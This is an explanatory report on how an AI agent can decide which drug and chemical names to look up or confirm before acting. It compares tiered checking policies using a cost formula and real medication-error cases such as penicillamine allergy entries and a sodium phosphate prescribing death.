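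In 100 of the 176 cases, the clinician had ordered fluticasone and then switched to fluticasone nasal spray. An ingredient code can't reveal this error, because the order named the right substance but the wrong product. Without those cases, the rate falls to about 0.6 per thousand. In two of the remaining cases, a clinician had ordered hydralazine but meant hydroxyzine. Only 3 of the 39 pairs of names appeared on the most widely used list of confusing drug names, so a check that compared purposes only for listed pairs would have missed most of them.

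Clinicians saw about 724 alerts for every error caught, which is a lot for people who already tire of pop-ups. The number was high partly because the hospital had designed the alerts to fill gaps in its problem lists, and an incomplete list triggers an alert even when the drug is correct. An agent could first search the whole record, including the doctor's notes and the patient's own messages, for a reason to prescribe the drug, and interrupt the user only if it found none.

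The comparison works best for drugs with few uses and patients with few conditions. A patient with high blood pressure and a rash could need either hydralazine or hydroxyzine, so both would pass the check.

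## How to decide which mentions are consequential

A gate can check only the names that reach it, so a tiered policy needs a way to choose which mentions to check. Five signals can help: the action a mention feeds, whether its value flows into a later action, the hazard of the substance, how easily people confuse the name, and the model's uncertainty. Each signal misses some dangerous mentions. Combining the signals with the burden of a check gives a simple rule. Under plausible assumptions, the rule favours looking up every substance silently and asking the user only about those in an order.

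### The action and what flows into it

The easiest signal to use is the tool the agent is about to call. A developer can list the tools that place orders, release prescriptions, start a synthesis or record a dose, and have the program check the drug or chemical name before each one runs. The program doesn't have to interpret the request, because it can match the tool's name against the list.

Checking names only before an ordering tool runs leaves out actions that people take themselves. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "the blood pressure tablets", and the agent answers about the wrong tablets. No ordering tool runs, but the patient may still take the ibuprofen. This rule also leaves out tools that only read or save information, such as one that updates the allergy list.

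A program can find some of these mentions by recording where each value came from. When a drug code appears in an order, the program traces it back to a line of the patient's record and marks that mention as consequential. Security engineers use a similar technique, called taint tracking, to follow untrusted data through software.

Tracing works well when the agent copies a value, but not when a name influences the model's choice without appearing in the order. If the record mentions a rash after ampicillin, a careful agent will propose something other than the related drug amoxicillin. The order then doesn't include "ampicillin", even though misreading that word would have changed the order.

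*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this kind of influence in a benchmark where an agent has incomplete records and can ask an operator for the missing facts. Each decision is an optimization problem, so a solver can calculate a *regret* for each missing fact, which is in effect how much worse the plan is without it. Few pharmacy decisions have an exact best answer, but a developer could run a similar test by swapping one drug name in a test record and seeing whether the agent's orders change. Doing this for every name in every live session would take far more work than looking the names up.

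### The hazard of the substance

Lists of dangerous substances are easy to search, but they serve different purposes. Governments control drugs mainly because people misuse them. Insulin is a high-alert drug but not a controlled one, so a pharmacy that relied only on the list of controlled drugs would treat it as ordinary.

A more serious weakness is that checking a list only works if the agent has the right substance. In the Chicago study of indication alerts, Galanter and colleagues found five cases in which clinicians entered propranolol, a heart drug, instead of the anaesthetic propofol, and two in which they entered hydralazine instead of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. Checking "hydralazine" against a list of controlled drugs would have found nothing. An agent can partly correct for this by also treating a name as hazardous if people often confuse it with a name on the list.

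Hazard lists also give little information about which drugs are dangerous to go without. A multivitamin is harmless, but a patient who receives one instead of the diabetes drug metformin goes untreated. Galanter and colleagues recorded one case in which a clinician confused the two, though in the safer direction, entering metformin when they wanted the multivitamin.

### How confusable the name is

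Software can score the similarity of two names by spelling or by sound. The simplest spelling score counts the letters one must change, add or remove to turn one name into the other. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine each have eleven letters and differ in three ("oxy" versus "ala"), so about 73 percent of the letters match. A sound score converts both names into speech sounds and can count a swap between similar sounds, such as "p" and "b", as a smaller difference than a swap between dissimilar ones.

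The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a free program, POCA, that scores how similar drug names are in spelling and in sound. According to the FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* page, users can compare a name with those in several collections, including RxNorm. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and the combined score is the average of the two. The FDA's *Update on Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis Tool* classes pairs of names with a combined score of 70 or more as highly similar.

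A POCA cut-off of 70 would miss about half of the pairs already on safety lists. In *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, Karet (2023) ran POCA on 95 pairs of generic names for which the FDA or ISMP recommends Tall Man lettering, and only 48 percent scored 70 or more. Morphine and hydromorphone, which staff still mix up, sometimes fatally, scored 56, the average of 76 for spelling and 36 for sound. Metformin and the antibiotic metronidazole had the lowest score, 46, yet Galanter and colleagues found three cases of confusion between them.

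Lowering the cut-off to 55 would catch 94 percent of the pairs but also flag many names that nobody confuses. Even at a cut-off of 70, each drug name in Karet's study resembled about 11 other marketed names on average. For 72 percent of the names, POCA rated at least one other drug as more similar than the one paired with it on the safety list.

How often people use each drug probably matters too. In Galanter's study, nitroprusside, a rarely used drug, triggered 19 alerts, and in 6 of them the clinician wanted nitroglycerin. Simvastatin triggered 13,625 alerts, which led to only one correction, to simethicone. A clinician who enters a rare name may well have meant a common one, and a similarity score doesn't reflect this.

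Another approach is to measure confusion directly. In *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) tested 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians on 77 drug names, presenting each name in conditions that made it hard to see, hear or remember. Participants typed the name they thought they had perceived and then selected it from a menu.

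The researchers compared each name's error rate in these tests with its reported error rate at a national pharmacy chain. The correlation was r = 0.50 (r² = 0.25), so the tests account for about a quarter of the variation in the log-adjusted pharmacy rates. That is enough to help rank names by risk, but too weak to predict the error rate of any one drug. Pharmacies don't report every error, which may have weakened the correlation.

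*Cognitive tests predict real-world errors* (Schroeder, Salomon and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, had found a relationship for pairs of names. The newer result is more useful to an agent, which usually has only one name and not the others the writer might have meant. Lambert and colleagues note that people confuse hydroxyzine with both hydralazine and hydrochlorothiazide. The patient in the pharmacy example has hydroxyzine and hydrochlorothiazide on record.

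These tests studied people, and a language model may confuse names for different reasons, so a developer would have to measure the model's error rate separately. A similarity score also would not flag "copper sulfate" or "AP", where the problem is that one name has several meanings.

### The model's uncertainty

A program can ask the model how confident it is in each name, or estimate this from the model's internal activations, and look up only the doubtful ones. This works if the model is unsure when it is wrong, but it may be confident about a wrong name that looks familiar. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies how models respond to invented drug names such as "dimicillin", which looks like a penicillin because it joins a nonsense stem to the ending of ampicillin. The paper also cites a study in which models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. A resolver should find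 no exact match for such names, but an agent that looks up only the names it doubts may never look them up.

A model's uncertainty also fails to catch mistakes made by whoever wrote the name. If a doctor types "hydroxyzine" but means hydralazine, the model can be sure what hydroxyzine is and still order the wrong drug. The patient's diagnosis is a better clue to the mistake than anything the model knows about the word. Conversely, a model may be very unsure about an obscure dye that is mentioned in a footnote and that nobody intends to buy.

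### When a check is worth its cost

The five signals don't have to agree, because they help estimate different parts of the expected loss from an unchecked mention. That loss is *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the name refers to the wrong substance, *q* is the chance that the error reaches an action, and *L* is the loss in dollars if it does.

A check that catches a share *d* of these errors and costs *c* lowers the expected loss to p × q × (1 − d) × L, but adds *c*. It therefore pays when

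p × q × d × L > c

Confusability and the model's uncertainty mostly affect *p*. The action and the flow of values determine *q*, while the hazard of the substance and the type of action affect *L*. A mention can be worth checking even if most of these signals look harmless, provided the product of *p*, *q* and *L* is large enough.

This is a simple case of the *value of information*, which is how much learning something is expected to improve a decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966) and applies it to agents that can interrupt a task to ask a question.

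Suppose p = 0.005, d = 0.5 and L = $10,000, all assumed for illustration. If a background mention has a 1 percent chance of reaching an action (q = 0.01), checking it is worth 0.005 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $0.25. That justifies a one-cent lookup but not a one-dollar confirmation. For a drug in an order, q = 1 and the check is worth $25, which justifies either.

The value of *p* is uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues put the rate of wrong drugs at roughly one per thousand prescriptions in the United States, a fifth of the assumed figure, but the better version of RxMap returned wrong codes for 3.1 percent of messy survey entries. Checking the background mention is worth 5 cents at p = 0.001 and $1.50 at p = 0.03. The lookup is worth more than it costs at either value, but a question about a background name is worth more than it costs only at the higher one. This supports asking more often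 about records full of misspellings and abbreviations.

There is no good general estimate of *d* either. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports errors in 34 of 120 test orders under current practice and in 8 of 120 with a tool that starts from the patient's condition, about 76 percent fewer. But the count includes every kind of order error, and the tool changes how people prescribe instead of checking the order afterwards. For confirmations, the coding testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent may be a closer estimate. Even at that rate, a question about an ordered drug is worth $6.80. It costs more than it is worth only if the user catches fewer than 2 percent of errors.

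The one-dollar cost assigned to a confirmation is deliberately high. The 20-second question priced earlier costs about 17 cents, and the rest allows for the interruption. If a question cost only 17 cents, asking would be worthwhile even for the background mention. The case against asking about every name therefore depends heavily on how interruptions affect the user's attention.

False alarms also add to the cost. If a check wrongly stops a share *f* of correct names, and each false alarm costs *w* to sort out, *c* rises by (1 − p) × f × w. In the mail-order pharmacy records that Lester and colleagues analysed, about one comparison in a thousand raised a false alarm. If each false alarm cost $1 to sort out, that rate would add a tenth of a cent to the cost of every lookup. The community pharmacies' rate of 34 per thousand would add about 3.4 cents, still far less than the 25 cents the lookup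 is worth.

### How the size of the loss changes the answer

The loss, *L*, is hard to estimate because it can range from a returned bottle to a death. In this table, *L* varies while p = 0.005 and d = 0.5 stay fixed.

| Loss if the error reaches an action | Value of checking a background mention (q = 0.01) | Value of checking an ordered substance (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.0025 | $0.25 |
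| $400 | $0.01 | $1 |
| $10,000 | $0.25 | $25 |
| $100,000 | $2.50 | $250 |

For a background mention, the one-cent lookup breaks even if an error that reaches an action would cause a $400 loss. A confirmation for an ordered substance has the same break-even point, because it costs a hundred times as much and the error is a hundred times as likely to reach an action. With the higher rate of false alarms, the lookup's break-even point rises to about $1,750.

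A laboratory that orders the wrong solvent and sends it back might lose $100. To avoid that loss, the agent should look up the solvent it is ordering, but looking up every other chemical in the protocol isn't worth the cost, and neither is asking a question that costs $1. A laboratory that is about to heat the solvent with something reactive could lose much more if the solvent is wrong, so the same name can warrant different checks depending on the action.

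Under this rule, the agent should ask about even a background mention when the loss would exceed $40,000. This result needs caution because the formula assumes that questions don't affect each other. If users read each question less carefully as the number grows, *d* falls for all of them, including the one about the order.

The rule also gives the minimum *q*, the chance that a mention reaches an action, at which each check is worth its cost. With a loss of $10,000, *q* must be above 0.04 percent for a lookup and above 4 percent for a confirmation. A developer therefore needs only a rough estimate of *q* to justify a lookup but a better one to justify a confirmation. A tiered policy still lets through some errors, including cases where an agent misjudges *q*.

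### Three policies in the pharmacy

The pharmacy session contains twelve substances, and one of them, naproxen, is in an order. Suppose each of the other eleven has a 1 percent chance of affecting an action and the earlier values still apply. With no checks, the expected loss is $50 from naproxen and 50 cents from each of the others, for a total of $55.50.

A strict check consists of a lookup and a confirmation. If the lookup catches half of the errors and the confirmation catches half of the rest, a quarter of the errors get through.

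| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $55.50 | $55.50 |
| Strict checks for all twelve | $12.12 | $13.88 | $26.00 |
| Strict check only at the order | $1.01 | $18.00 | $19.01 |
| Silent lookups for all, confirmation only at the order | $1.12 | $15.25 | $16.37 |

Looking up all twelve drugs silently and asking for one confirmation is cheapest. Compared with checking only at the order, the eleven extra lookups cost 11 cents and prevent $2.75 of expected loss. Asking about those eleven drugs as well would cost another $11 and prevent only about $1.38.

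The strict policy looks worse if people tire of questions. If twelve questions in a row reduced the user's catch rate from 50 to 25 percent, the policy's total would rise to $32.93. The evidence for such a decline is limited, but the strict policy ranks last of the three checking policies even without the decline.

"Silent" lookups will sometimes lead to a question, because the agent has to do something when the result doesn't match. At the mail-order pharmacy's rate of about one mismatch per thousand, eleven background lookups would raise a question roughly once in 90 sessions. At 34 per thousand, they would raise about three questions in every eight sessions, at an average cost of 37 cents per session. That is still well below this policy's $2.64 advantage over checking only at the order. Some failed lookups need no question. Lester and colleagues found 872 pairs of records with no RxNorm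 code, and their most frequent examples included blood glucose strips, lancets and vitamin tablets.

The eleven background drugs don't all have the same *q*. If the ampicillin entry in the allergy list has a 20 percent chance of affecting a later prescription, the expected loss from leaving it unchecked is $10. A lookup reduces that loss by $5, and a confirmation question afterwards reduces it by another $2.50, so the question is also worth asking here if it costs $1. With these values, a question after a lookup is worthwhile for any mention with more than an 8 percent chance of reaching an action. The best policy for this session may therefore be twelve lookups and two questions.

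The ranking also depends on how much an error costs. If each error cost only $100, a single lookup at the order would be cheapest, at about 32 cents in total compared with 56 cents for no checks. Adding a confirmation would raise the total above a dollar. The calculation supports silent lookups throughout a pharmacy session more strongly than it does when an agent is reading a chemistry paper from which nobody plans to order anything.

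### Methods that learn when to call a tool

Researchers have trained programs to decide whether a tool call is worthwhile, which could seem to make estimating this by hand unnecessary. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the When2Tool benchmark, which has 18 types of task, ranging from easy to nearly impossible without a tool. For example, a model may have to name the capital of France or give a fact about an invented place that only the tool can supply.

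The researchers had each model answer tasks without tools and labelled the ones it failed as needing a tool. They then trained a small classifier to predict this label from the model's internal activations, much like the need estimator that Wu and colleagues built for web search. If the classifier predicts that a tool is unnecessary, the program starts the model's reply with a statement that the model can solve the problem directly. Otherwise, it starts the reply with a statement that the model needs a tool.

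Across six open models, this cut tool calls by 38 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A prompt telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly saved about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The models cut necessary calls along with unnecessary ones, and accuracy fell most on the hard tasks. A developer who simply tells an agent to look up "only important names" could get a similar result.

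Like Wu and colleagues' estimator, the classifier predicts whether the model needs help, not how much harm a mistake would do. The 1.7-point loss also weights all tasks equally. In a pharmacy, it would matter a great deal whether the additional errors were in drug facts given in a chat or in names on prescriptions.

Cost-aware stopping is closer in form to the rule p × q × d × L > c. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CAM-DF, a method that takes a list of tools another program has ranked by relevance and decides how far down the list to go before the agent starts work. A selection scores one point if it includes every tool the task requires and zero otherwise, minus a penalty for each tool included. In the simplest version, adding the next tool is worthwhile if the rise in expected value, divided by the tool's cost, is at least a set threshold.

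In a live test on retail customer service, CAM-DF gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the 7 tools for reading information. The agent completed 67 percent of its tasks, compared with 58 percent when it had all seven. The difference could be due to chance, and the test was too small to show that limiting the tools does no harm.

CAM-DF's payoff doesn't include harm either. The penalty for a missing tool is one point when a customer wants to exchange a shirt, and it would be the same if a patient needed a blood thinner. But the method weights each training example by the payoff at stake, so a developer could replace the single point with an estimate of the harm.

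The four clinically significant mismatches in Lester and colleagues' records would be far too few to train a program to recognise dangerous orders. To get more examples, a developer would have to plant errors or ask pharmacists to rate hypothetical ones, and the program would then learn the pharmacists' judgement of harm.

### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

The alternative to estimating harm from data is to ask the model which mentions matter. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has models make a similar calculation before asking the user a question. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, and the program calculates the expected value of the best action under those probabilities. The model then imagines possible answers to the question and revises the probabilities for each one. The agent asks the question if the expected improvement in value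 outweighs the burden of asking.

With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method of taking the stakes into account matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test, the model had to either guess an animal or diagnose a disease, and a correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct animal. With a small penalty per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best rule based on confidence alone. However, the researchers set the stakes, so the model never had to work out for itself that a wrong diagnosis is worse than a wrong animal.

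*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) later tested several ways of limiting the questions that eight models asked in customer service, with less encouraging results. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. The attention cost counts each question and adds a penalty for any that are hard to read or avoidable. Both measures range from 0 to 100.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost |
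|---|---|---|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Questions that pass a value-of-information test | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Fixed limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Fixed limit, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The value-of-information test lowered the reward and saved no attention. The fixed limit cut attention use by more than half and kept about 90 percent of the reward. This is only a partial test of Dong and colleagues' method, because the adapted version compared the burden of a question with how much the answer would reveal about the user's needs. It left out how much the answer would improve the outcome, which matters most for drug names.

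The review in the last row is a useful pattern for an agent's confirmations. Before the agent asks a question, a second call to the same model checks it against the user's earlier answers and past tool results. The review blocks questions the agent can settle without the user and can replace a vague question with a clearer one. Without the stored answers, the review lowered both the reward and the judged value of the questions for the same amount of user attention.

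Zhang and colleagues' limit also excluded confirmations that the shop's policy required. A pharmacy could likewise require confirmation for certain orders and limit only the other confirmations.

Simple rules also did fairly well in Feng and colleagues' experiments. When all tools cost the same, a hand-written rule that chose tools by keywords in the request, then added highly ranked ones, scored 0.350. A learned program that predicted whether the agent had enough tools scored 0.352. When costs varied most, the hand-written rule scored 0.272 and the learned program 0.244. CAM-DF scored highest in both cases, at 0.400 and 0.298, but the retail test had only 67 tasks, and its lead over the hand-written rule was not statistically clear.

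If fixed rules decide which mentions are consequential, a pharmacist can also read, dispute and test those rules before any patient is involved. The rules would apply the same way however busy the day had been. They might require a strict check for every order, dispensing step, synthesis, dose and allergy-list change, and for every name that people often confuse with a high-alert drug.

Rules can't anticipate everything, and a capable model may notice that a passing remark about "the blood pressure tablets" is about to affect what a patient takes. But models differ widely in how well they judge what to ask. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the other six models. A sensible arrangement lets the model add checks but never remove one that the rules require. The model may then make an unnecessary lookup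 or ask an unnecessary question about a harmless name, but an ordered drug will still be checked even if the model wrongly judges it harmless.

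## Errors that a tiered policy lets through

A check before an order covers only the name in that order. It can't undo a mistake the agent made earlier, and it doesn't run when the harm comes from advice, an allergy list or an incomplete interaction check. Looking up every name would prevent some of these errors, but fewer than one might expect. In the three real cases below, a lookup would have confirmed the name because it belonged to a real substance. The cost estimates are again based on about a cent per lookup and a dollar per confirmation.

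### A wrong name early in the plan

Suppose a chemist gives an agent an old protocol that calls for "TEA" and asks it to find a better procedure and order whatever is missing. TEA can mean triethylamine, a volatile base common in organic synthesis, or triethanolamine, a thick liquid used in cosmetics. The agent assumes triethanolamine, searches for procedures that use it, finds one and drafts an order.

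The program at the gate then reads the line the agent cites as its source, which is now in the new procedure, where "triethanolamine" is written in full. The code matches and the name has only one meaning, so the order goes through.

Looking up every mention might have prevented this. A search for "TEA" at the start could have returned both substances, and the agent would have had to choose between them. But a resolver that settles ambiguous names by a vote, as PubChem does, might have returned one answer without showing the other.

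The cheapest remedy is for the gate to accept only the user's own words or a document the user supplied as a source. The program then looks up "TEA", finds two candidates and asks the user which one is meant. This adds no lookups and costs only the dollar for the question. It doesn't help if the early name shaped the plan but doesn't appear in the order. To cover that case, the agent can also look up each substance name before using it in a search, at a cent per name.

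Even then, the agent may use the right name but misunderstand what the drug does. *What's in a Name?* describes a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, that confused antazoline, an antihistamine, with naphazoline, a decongestant, and attributed one drug's action to the other. A resolver would return the correct code for antazoline without correcting this confusion. Including the drug's class in the lookup result would add a few tokens, but it would at least put the correct fact in the model's context.

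### Advice that someone acts on

In August 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report about a 60-year-old man with bromism, or bromide poisoning. He was worried about the harms of sodium chloride (table salt) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. He then replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* adds that he bought the bromide online and arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations.

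What ChatGPT wrote is unknown, because the doctors who reported the case could not verify the exchange. Their report says the man made the swap "after consultation with ChatGPT", as quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. That wording doesn't establish that ChatGPT recommended eating bromide. It may have, or it may have listed bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other use, such as cleaning, and the man may have applied the answer to food. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a newspaper headline for sensationalising a less dramatic article.

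There was apparently no mistake about the name. "Sodium bromide" is unambiguous, and the man bought sodium bromide, so neither policy would have stopped him. The case matters here because he placed the order himself, so a gate on an agent's ordering tool would never have run. OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions, but a user can still take an answer as an instruction.

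A naming error can cause harm in the same way. Suppose the patient in the pharmacy example asks which tablet makes him get up at night to urinate. The answer is hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, which appears in his record as "hctz". If the agent reads "hctz" as hydroxyzine, the patient may stop taking the wrong drug. A tiered policy that checks only orders would miss this error, but an agent that looked up every name would probably catch it, since RxNorm's search matches "hctz" to hydrochlorothiazide.

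The remedy is to treat a reply as a consequential action whenever it advises someone to take, stop, mix or buy a substance. Before the user sees the reply, the program looks up the names in it and the wording they came from. For one or two names, this costs a cent or two and takes a few seconds.

Advice like the bromide swap needs a different check, which asks what the user intends to do with the substance. Asking a question such as "Do you want this for food or for cleaning?" costs a dollar under the earlier assumption. A fixed rule could limit the question to conversations in which someone plans to swallow a chemical that is neither a food nor a current medicine.

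### A wrong entry in the allergy list

NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025), issued on 20 November, concerns staff who record a penicillin allergy as an allergy to penicillamine. Penicillamine is a treatment for severe rheumatoid arthritis and Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, and is not an antibiotic.

The alert traces the error to two kinds of menu. Some systems search only the names of individual drugs. Penicillin is a group of drugs, so a nurse who types "penicill" sees only penicillamine. Other systems show drugs and groups together in alphabetical order, which puts penicillamine just above penicillin.

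Once a penicillin allergy is recorded as a penicillamine allergy, the software won't warn anyone who prescribes a penicillin. The error can also spread to other hospitals and clinics through shared records. NHS England searched its incident databases for 2021 to 2023 and found 315 relevant reports, including one death. Staff at a nursing home knew or could have known that a resident was allergic to penicillin, but the GP's record named penicillamine. The resident was given penicillin for an infection, had an anaphylactic reaction and died.

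The other 314 reports recorded low or no harm, which NHS England credits to staff who noticed the error in time. The true number of wrong entries is larger. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*, Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety, estimates that staff report about 1 in 100 prescribing errors. Allergy entries may have a different reporting rate, so multiplying 315 by 100 might not give the true number.

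An agent could make the same error when it uses one of these menus to update the allergy list of a patient who wrote "I'm allergic to penicillin". The narrowest tiered policy doesn't check the name before that update. Looking up every name helps only if the resolver recognises drug groups. A resolver that covers only individual drugs has the same gap as the menu, and an approximate search might offer penicillamine, a different drug, as a near match.

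The remedy is to compare the chosen entry with the patient's own words before changing the allergy list. That costs a cent, plus a dollar when the two differ. A fixed warning for this one pair costs even less. NHS England suggests showing a message when someone selects penicillamine, explaining that the drug is not a penicillin antibiotic. True penicillamine allergies are rare, so the warning would seldom interrupt someone who had chosen correctly.

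An error is harder for an agent to catch when it is already in the record. An allergy wrongly entered as "penicillamine" resolves to a real drug, so both policies accept it. The only clue is that penicillamine allergy is so uncommon. NHS England has given health services until 20 November 2026 to find every patient with a recorded penicillamine allergy and review the entry. *Penicillamine allergy updated memo 2026* (2026), from Bedfordshire, Luton and Milton Keynes ICB, a local NHS body, advises general practices to repeat the search periodically.

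An agent could flag each such entry it finds, but it shouldn't change "penicillamine" to "penicillin" by itself, because a few patients really are allergic to penicillamine. A false penicillin label also does harm, because the patient then gets other antibiotics, which treat some serious infections less well. According to NHS England, about 6 percent of people have a penicillin allergy on record, and up to 90 to 95 percent of those labels may be inaccurate. So a clinician has to review each entry. A ten-minute review would cost $5 at the $30 an hour used earlier, and more if a doctor does it.

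NHS England also asked two suppliers of drug data whether they could fix the problem at the source. It concluded that this would not remove the risk, because hospitals configure their systems too differently. A better resolver would likewise leave some risk in the surrounding software.

### A name that the interaction checker can't match

Suppose a patient takes twelve drugs and supplements, including warfarin, a blood thinner, and St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can weaken warfarin's effect. The agent sends the list to an interaction checker. The resolver covers medicines but not supplements, so it finds no code for St John's wort, and the program drops the name and carries on. The checker compares the other eleven and reports no interactions, and the agent passes on this result as though it covered all twelve.

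A pairwise check that is missing one name skips every pair that includes that substance. Among *n* substances there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve substances make 66. Omitting one of the twelve leaves 11 pairs unchecked, a sixth of the total, and omitting two leaves 21 unchecked, almost a third.

Looking up every name doesn't solve this by itself. The lookup for St John's wort fails earlier in the session, but the result is the same if the program discards failed lookups. Misspellings can have the same effect. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* notes that misspelled search terms can contribute to medication errors in ordering systems.

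This error is the cheapest to fix. The program only has to show a line such as "11 of 12 checked; not checked: St John's wort", which takes about 20 tokens and costs at most a few hundredths of a cent. An approximate search for the missing name costs another cent. Showing this line is better than asking a question because many unmatched items are harmless. In the mail-order pharmacy's records, they were often test strips and lancets.

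### A wrong judgement about what matters

A tiered policy can also fail when the program that sorts mentions puts one in the wrong tier. A chemist might ask for a summary of a paper that mentions "copper sulfate", and the program would reasonably mark the name as background. If the chemist then writes "order what they used" and the program reuses the old label, the order skips the strict check.

In the pharmacy session, an unchecked naproxen order has an expected loss of $50, and a strict check cuts that to $12.50. If the program wrongly skips the check on one order in twenty, the average loss rises by $1.88. If the agent has already looked up every name silently, an order that skips the check misses only the confirmation, and the average loss rises by 63 cents. The extra lookups cost 11 cents a session.

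A resolve-everything policy avoids this error for lookups because the agent looks up every name. But the agent still has to decide which names to ask the user about, and it can make the same kind of error there.

A fixed rule that triggers the strict check on every call to an ordering tool requires no work beyond the checks themselves. The sorting program can then only add checks. A developer can measure how often it fails to add a needed check by planting names whose importance is known. If the program misses none of about 300 planted names, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent.

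### A valid code for the wrong substance

In May 2024, a doctor at a London hospital prescribed sodium acid phosphate for a premature baby who should have had sodium chloride. Wilcox (2026), the coroner who investigated the baby's death, describes what followed in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*.

The dose was about five times the recommended dose for a baby her size. Excess phosphate binds calcium in the blood, so the baby's calcium level fell and her heart slowed. An inherited heart condition made the effect worse. She died on 10 May, aged three weeks. The doctor told the court that they had chosen the wrong drug from a drop-down menu.

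This was a human error in a coded system with no AI involved, but it is relevant because the system already did what a lookup is meant to do. Every item on such a menu is a real product with a valid entry. Looking up "sodium acid phosphate" would have returned sodium acid phosphate, whether the lookup took place at the first mention or just before the order. Language models are poor at spotting mismatches between names and codes, but asking one to compare them would not have helped here anyway, because the name and code matched.

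A pharmacist did find the error at about 11:30, from other evidence. The baby's records showed low sodium, which pointed to sodium chloride as the intended drug, and the phosphate dose was far too high. The pharmacist reached the doctor at about 14:30 and raised both points. The doctor lowered the dose at about 15:00, just after the fourth dose, but did not stop the drug.

An order for the wrong substance will often have an odd dose, because the prescriber was thinking of another drug. If the gate warns about the dose first, the user may correct the dose and keep the wrong drug. It would be safer for the gate to confirm the substance before showing any dose warning.

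The remedy is to compare the drug with the patient's condition, as in the indication alerts described earlier. Here the program would have checked for a condition that phosphate treats and found low sodium instead. The comparison takes little computation, but the false alarms can be a heavy burden.

If a doctor types "sodium chloride" and the agent picks the wrong menu item, the gate can compare the choice with the typed words. When a person picks from the menu directly, the choice may be the only record of what they meant. The gate's check is less reliable when the words come from speech recognition. Julia Scott, a hospital pharmacist interviewed by The Pharmaceutical Journal, warns that software that writes notes from spoken consultations could transcribe "penicillin" as "penicillamine". The gate would then compare the order with a transcript that was already wrong.

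Requiring one more letter in a menu search can also help, and it takes almost no extra effort. Scott points out that typing "gaba" can bring up both gabapentin and pregabalin, whereas "gabap" leaves only gabapentin. The extra letter would not have fixed the allergy menus, where typing the first eight letters of "penicillin" brings up only penicillamine.

Franklin suspects that electronic prescribing has shifted name errors to the doctor's choice of drug more than it has prevented them. When a handwritten prescription led to a name error, the doctor usually had the right drug in mind and someone else misread the handwriting. Doctors choosing from a menu are more likely to pick the wrong drug themselves, and everyone afterwards reads it correctly. The article cites a London hospital study that fits this view. After the hospital introduced electronic prescribing, wrong doses and illegible orders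 became less common, but wrong drugs became more common.

### How models treat names that nobody has checked

Three 2026 studies of how language models handle drug names from memory help explain why an unchecked background name can be riskier than it looks.

*What's in a Name?*, from June, used a list of 655 name parts that signal a drug's class, such as the ending "-cillin". For nearly every one, the researchers took a real drug (ampicillin), an invented drug with the same ending (dimicillin) and a nonsense word (dimiglimto). They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and several small medical models. In one task, the models answered a multiple-choice question about what the drug was, with "non-existent drug" among the options. In the other, they judged whether the drug suited a particular condition.

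Models accepted the invented drugs more readily than the nonsense words. This effect was stronger in the larger models on the multiple-choice task, so a more capable model may be no safer here. Two medical models often treated even the nonsense words as medicines.

The researchers then examined 70 answers that had treated an invented drug as real. About 79 percent contained facts about an actual drug, often because the model mistook the invented name for a brand or alias of that drug. A pharmacist who recognised those facts might well trust the rest of the answer. In another test of three models, most answers that accepted an invented or nonsense name expressed no uncertainty.

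The models' explanations gave little warning either. When asked for reasons, one medical model chose the definition that matched the name's ending for 42 of 70 invented drugs, but mentioned the ending in only 2 of those 42 answers. Asking models to reason before answering made them more cautious, but they also rejected slightly more real drugs.

In the test mentioned earlier, from the January 2026 preprint *Drug or Pokémon?* by Henry, Smith and colleagues, models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Few of those names have a standard drug ending, so appearing on a medication list may be enough for a model to mistake a word for a drug name.

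A lookup should expose such names, and a warning in the prompt may also help. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that a one-line caution sharply reduced how often chatbots elaborated on invented medical terms. Those terms were diseases, symptoms and tests, so the effect could differ for drug names.

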